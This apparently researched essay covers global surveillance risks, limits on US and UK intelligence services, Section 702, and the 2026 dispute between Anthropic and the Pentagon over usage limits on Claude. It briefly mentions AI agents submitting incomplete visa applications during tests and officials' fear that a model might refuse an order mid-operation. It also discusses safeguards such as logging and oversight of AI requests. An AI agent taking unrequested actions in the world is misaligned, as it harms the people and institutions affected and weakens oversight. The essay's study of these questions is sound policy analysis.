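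A world government would have no foreign rivals to fall behind, and its future leaders could not visit a better-run country. Technology might also solve the succession problem. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* mentions leaders who live much longer, and AI that keeps carrying out a dead ruler's wishes might have the same effect.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a world government by moving abroad. Emigration has weakened dictatorships before. East Germany built the Berlin Wall after millions of its people had left, and in 1989, when the regime was already in trouble, thousands more fled through Hungary.

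Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, according to Econlib (2008). He also thought that people who turned to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make a greater one more likely.

There are reasons to think the risk is lower. 80,000 Hours points out that a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home and political change, and that no totalitarian state has come close. A world government could also begin as a loose federation with few powers. But Caplan's argument applies especially strongly to Turchin's plan, in which a government already used to secrecy would begin with conquest, remove its rivals and install the surveillance. If that government then became totalitarian, it would already have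 overcome most of the obstacles 80,000 Hours lists.

### Sharing control

Some of these dangers would be smaller if nobody could use the system alone. Under one approach, which Bostrom calls "structured transparency", several independent bodies would have to agree before officials could see a recording, and the officials would see only what they needed, with names and faces hidden where possible.

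Suppose five bodies each hold a key and decide independently whether to approve a search. Each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive search and a 5% chance of refusing a search in a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that an abusive search goes ahead | Chance that a necessary search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | almost none |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 23% |

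Requiring three keys does well on both counts, but only while the bodies holding them stay independent. A government that could bribe, threaten or hack three of them would control the whole system. In Turchin's plan one state has just defeated all the others, so it is hard to see who could hold a key against its wishes.

Ordinary people could do some of the checking. Bostrom suggests sending an anonymous recording to 100 random citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it deserved a closer look. If each citizen had an independent 5% chance of wrongly raising the alarm, about 3% of harmless recordings would reach the authorities. Shared prejudices would make this much more common for recordings of unpopular minorities.

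Turchin briefly considered replacing central surveillance with transparency everywhere. The writer David Brin had argued for this in *The Transparent Society* (1998), saying that if cameras were going to spread anyway, citizens should be able to watch the police as well. This would leave no unwatched authority at the centre. But people who see an abuse may be unable to stop it, and viewers of public recordings from a laboratory could learn how to make the very thing the surveillance was meant to prevent.

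Treaties are a more tested way for states to monitor each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, without either having to dominate the other first. Each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

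Inspections work best when the forbidden thing is large or noisy. The biological weapons treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union hid an enormous weapons programme while it was a member. A small laboratory would be even easier to hide. Very large AI data centres are easier to find, so states could probably check a limit on training the biggest models more easily than a ban on dangerous biology.

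The network that detects nuclear explosions comes closest to global surveillance under shared control. Its roughly 300 stations and laboratories around the world measure tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, and every member state can see the data. It is designed for this one purpose and would be nearly useless for finding dissidents. Governments built it to enforce a 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

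## What limits intelligence services, and do the limits hold?

Unlike the network that detects nuclear tests, an intelligence service can use most of its equipment against dissidents, so the public has to rely on rules and on people who can enforce them.

| Limit | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Law | It forbids some acts and requires permission for others | Government lawyers may interpret it in secret |
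| Courts | Judges approve surveillance in advance or hear complaints later | People who don't know that a service watched them can't complain |
| Legislatures | Members hold hearings, control budgets and let powers expire | They depend on the service for information |
| Inspectors | Officials with access to the files look for abuses | A president may dismiss them |
| Leaks | An insider gives secrets to journalists | The insider risks prison and may reveal too much |
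| Suppliers | A company refuses to help or sets conditions | The government may compel it, punish it or go elsewhere |

A service can defeat most of these limits by hiding what it does from outsiders. In the United States, reform has often started with a leak.

### The Church Committee

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on the movement against the Vietnam War. The Senate set up an investigation the next month under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Until then Congress had asked the agencies few questions. The committee's reports, published in 1975 and 1976, described decades of abuse:

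- The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, and built an index of about 1.5 million names from them.
- The NSA obtained millions of private telegrams from three American companies under a secret arrangement that lasted from 1947 to 1975.
- The FBI once kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.
- FBI officials sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter, along with secret recordings of him, that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.
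- The CIA plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro.

The Church Committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had allowed agencies to handle political intelligence, and some had encouraged it, so rogue officers were only part of the problem. Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, warned in 1975 that a dictator who turned the NSA's technology on Americans could leave them "no place to hide".

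Both houses of Congress then created permanent intelligence committees, and President Gerald Ford banned political assassination. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping suspected spies inside the country. That court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. By the end of 2012 it had refused about a dozen of some 34,000 applications, although its judges often made the government change applications first. Few people were punished for the earlier abuses. A jury convicted two senior FBI officials of authorising illegal break-ins, and President Ronald Reagan pardoned them in 1981.

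The new limits lasted until after the September 11 attacks, when President George W. Bush secretly let the NSA collect some Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that FISA required. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. In 2008 Congress made much of the surveillance legal and protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help.

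### Section 702

The 2008 law added Section 702 to FISA. It lets agencies order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. Each year the surveillance court reviews the rules for choosing targets and for handling what the agencies collect, but it doesn't approve individual targets. If a target writes to an American, the agency may keep the exchange, and the FBI can later search for that American's messages without a warrant.

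The FBI has misused these searches. According to a letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, people have used Section 702 to look for protesters on the left and right, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2024 Congress required sign-off, written reasons and records for searches about Americans.

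Analysts then found, or perhaps already had, a way around the new rules. They could call up a large batch of messages and filter it down to one American without treating the filtering as a search. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that these searches escaped audits and the annual count. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court objected to the filters and reportedly ordered the government to rebuild them, but still authorised another year of collection.

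The public knows about this ruling only from press reports and senators' warnings. The government had a legal duty to publish the ruling or a summary by September 13. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that it was still secret in late October, when Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded its release.

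The government said that 98.9% of the FBI's searches about Americans had followed the rules. That figure excludes searches that nobody recorded. If agents logged 10,000 searches, of which 9,890 were proper, and made another 2,000 improper ones through a filter that didn't log them, the official rate would be 98.9%, but the true rate would be about 82%.

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which should give legislators strong leverage over the agencies. They used it in 2026, though not always out of concern about surveillance. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for an extension to 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules but no general warrant requirement. The Senate refused to take it up. On June 11 the House also rejected a short extension, by 218 votes to 198. Democrats opposed it because they did not want Bill Pulte, a housing official who was then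 acting Director of National Intelligence, to have the surveillance power. President Trump later said he would support renewal only if Congress also passed his elections bill.

The law lapsed on June 12, but collection went on because the court's March order remained valid for a year. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, he was more worried that companies might stop complying. He has some reason to worry, since Yahoo fought similar orders in 2007 and 2008, though it gave in after losing in court and facing fines of $250,000 a day.

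In late November, supporters of renewal wanted to attach it to a bill that Congress could hardly reject, such as the annual defence bill. The advocacy groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants. The court's order expires on March 17, 2027, when Democrats will control both houses.

### Buying the data instead

An agency can avoid some of these rules by buying information. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to data that anyone can buy, such as locations collected by phone apps and resold by brokers. The NSA acknowledged in a letter released in January 2024 that it bought some records of Americans' internet use, though not the content of their messages. The House voted that April to require a warrant for many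 such purchases, but the bill never became law.

Brokers often remove names from location data, but this protects people poorly. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Connecting each trail to a name still took work, but AI can automate much of it by matching a phone's usual night-time location to an address and then to other records. An intelligence service could learn who attends a mosque or meets a journalist without intercepting any messages.

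### Watchdogs that a president can dismiss

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is supposed to examine programmes like these from inside the government. It has five seats, divided between the parties, and its members can see secret files. In 2014 it studied the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed the year before. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme in 2015.

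In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members, leaving one part-time Republican. Travis LeBlanc, one of those dismissed, told Just Security that the board needs three members to conduct business or issue reports. The Record reported that it could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work the board had already approved.

LeBlanc and another member, Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025. Six weeks later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended their reinstatement. The case then waited for a Supreme Court decision about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. That decision, in mid-2026, expanded the president's power to remove executive officials, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. The privacy board's case returned to the appeals court in November.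 *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the members' argument that Congress had moved the board out of the president's office to make it independent.

In January 2025, Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate their own departments. A judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate them. The remaining inspectors have kept working. In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general said that the FBI's internal auditing office was understaffed, and declined to conclude that the bureau's search problems were "entirely in the past".

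### Britain's judges and ministers

Britain gives judges a larger role in individual cases. Under a 2016 law, a minister must sign the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and a serving or retired senior judge must then approve them. British services also collect messages in bulk, but they generally need a further warrant to read those of someone in Britain. This is close to what American reformers want for Section 702. The services also need a warrant to hold large sets of personal data, including data they have bought, though a 2024 law relaxed the rules for less private data. The prime minister appoints the judges who approve warrants, but normally can't remove one during a term without a vote in both houses of Parliament.

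British law also makes surveillance easier to challenge than US law does. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government was intercepting their messages. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal can hear complaints from people who only suspect interception. In 2015 the tribunal decided that GCHQ had unlawfully received intercepted messages from the NSA, because the public had not known the rules for sharing them. But the case would have been very difficult to bring without Snowden's leaks.

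The British system has its own gaps. The prime minister nominates the members of Parliament's intelligence committee and can delay its reports. In October 2019, Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russian interference, but it did not appear until July 2020, after a general election. In 2023 the tribunal found that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had for years held people's data in breach of legal safeguards. Even careful judges can wrongly approve a warrant if the service hasn't told them what it does with the data it collects.

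### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a supplier could set limits that the law did not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use allowed the models to be used for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

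In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. On January 9, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a lawful-use clause in all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it considers essential.

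Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a risk under two laws.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without human control. On surveillance, it argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, if an agency can legally buy data on the movements of millions of Americans, a lawful-use clause would let it use AI to work out where each of them prays, sleeps and protests.

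The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to letting a company decide. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that a supplier embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Officials also feared that a model might refuse an order during an operation and cost lives.

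That argument is serious for weapons but weaker for domestic surveillance, where officials may decide in secret what is lawful and the people watched may never find out. But Anthropic's limits were weaker than the dispute over them suggested, because they existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used its model, so an agency willing to break the contract could have done so unnoticed.

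Other companies were more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic that many suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, largely by citing existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, it said in March that it had added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, and that the NSA would need a separate agreement. xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work without announcing similar limits.

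OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic on paper but may have kept more control in practice, because it said its models would run only on its cloud, with its own safety software and with the involvement of employees who have security clearances. A supplier in that position can at least notice some abuses.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions under one law. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports the court's view that the company faced a "relatively contained" financial risk, whereas suspending the designation would have meant judges managing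 the military's AI supply during a war.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The officials did not seem to fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before declaring Anthropic a danger to it, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract afterwards. The NSA's use of Mythos makes that fear even harder to believe. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose such sweeping penalties.

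On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation 2–1. The law in Lin's case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covered risks from "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority therefore did not require bad intent. It was enough that Claude had refused some requests from another agency and might refuse during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too. The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, saying the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company spoke about AI safety.

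Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse expected a rehearing because the full court had reversed pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). On November 20 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still calling the company a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

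National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that, after this ruling, the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. The Pentagon might see a supplier that can enforce its limits as riskier than one that can only write them down. Anthropic could afford a long court fight, but a smaller company might have accepted the clause. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, more than eight months after it first sued.

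### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On October 4 Trump chose Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new group meant to coordinate federal policy on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Clayton already coordinates the country's spy agencies as Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

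It has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on February 1, 2027. At its first meeting, on October 15, it reportedly adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study risks to computer networks and infrastructure, biological risks, and risks from models that people fail to control.

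Clayton has since said that the government should be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He was considering whether to make AI companies report incidents, and gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. In November the Justice Department created a separate task force to protect American AI from foreign interference and fraud, which may make policy harder to coordinate.

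There are good reasons to involve an intelligence chief. Much of the evidence about foreign AI programmes is secret, and he can see it. AI companies are also targets for spies. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer in October of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. Clayton also has experience of regulation. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and has mentioned its methods as a model.

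But the agencies Clayton coordinates want to use the most capable models with few restrictions, so he has an interest in the rules he is helping to write. Michael has an even more direct interest, because he negotiated with Anthropic and then justified its designation. Clayton's record on openness is also discouraging so far. He and the attorney general were responsible for publishing the surveillance court's ruling, and six weeks after the deadline they had not done so. An intelligence chief's habits of secrecy are less suited to deciding how the government may use AI on its own citizens than to hunting foreign spies.

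The task force can only make recommendations, which limits both its danger and its usefulness. Democrats in Congress complained that Congress had given it no legal authority and that it could not replace enforceable rules. It might be better for the intelligence chief to advise on foreign threats and for someone whose agencies do not conduct surveillance to lead the work on civil liberties.

### Which safeguards could last?

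Several proposed safeguards against AI-enabled abuses would each help with some of Forethought's three risk factors for a coup, but all of these safeguards could be removed or weakened.

| Safeguard | What it might prevent | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company's flaw, hidden loyalty or refusal affecting every agency | Officials who award contracts |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Leaders replacing reluctant staff with obedient machines | The supplier, or an agency with its own copy |
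| Records open to overseers | Secret searches for opponents | Whoever runs the system, or decides what it records |
| Access for courts and legislatures | A few officials alone knowing what the AI can do | The executive, through secrecy, or a loyal majority |

Using several suppliers makes the government less dependent on any one company, but it does less to protect the public from the government. Suppose each supplier has an independent 80% chance of refusing to help with an abusive programme. The programme then has a 20% chance of going ahead with one supplier and a 67% chance with five, because officials need only one to agree. Hegseth made the same point when he told Anthropic how many others he could choose from. Competition would protect the public more if the suppliers shared a few limits, or if Congress wrote those limits into law so that no company could win a contract by dropping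 them.

A model that refuses unlawful orders would need a standard for what is unlawful. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers secretly advised the CIA that it could legally waterboard prisoners. A model trained to follow the government's lawyers would have accepted that advice, while one trained to overrule them would give its maker the kind of veto that the Pentagon objects to. A narrower rule, such as refusing to search for the messages of a judge, a journalist or a member of Congress without a valid court order, could avoid some of this conflict by leaving the decision to a judge. But after the September ruling, a supplier that built in such a refusal without the Pentagon's consent might risk its contracts, so the rule would probably need to come from Congress.

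Records are harder to object to because they don't stop an operation. They can also catch people who abuse a system often. If inspectors check a random 1% of searches, an official who makes ten improper searches has about a 10% chance of having at least one checked, while an official who makes 200 has an 87% chance. An inspector with a good AI model could read every record instead. The main weakness, which the Section 702 filters show, is that neither method would find a search that the system never logged. The technical rules should therefore require a record whenever anyone sees an American's messages, whatever the agency calls the step that led to them.

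Inspectors also need a copy that the agency can't alter. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security agencies, already gives each request a risk score, but the company can't see the scores. The system could send them to the surveillance court or an inspector general without revealing secrets to a private company. If the president can dismiss the inspector, the court is the safer recipient, because federal judges normally serve for life.

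Courts and legislatures would also need their own computers and people who understood the records. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners, they had to work on computers that the agency provided. The CIA's inspector general found in 2014 that five agency employees had improperly accessed the staff's files. Legislators who could test the same AI models on their own machines would not have to accept an agency's account of what the models can do. Party politics could still weaken oversight, since a majority may avoid embarrassing a president it supports, or care more about embarrassing one it opposes than about fixing problems.

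Congress can also use funding to constrain the agencies, since the chips that AI needs are expensive. It could have approved the agencies' $9 billion request on the condition that they keep complete records and give overseers access to them. But the administration had already moved money from elsewhere to start sooner.
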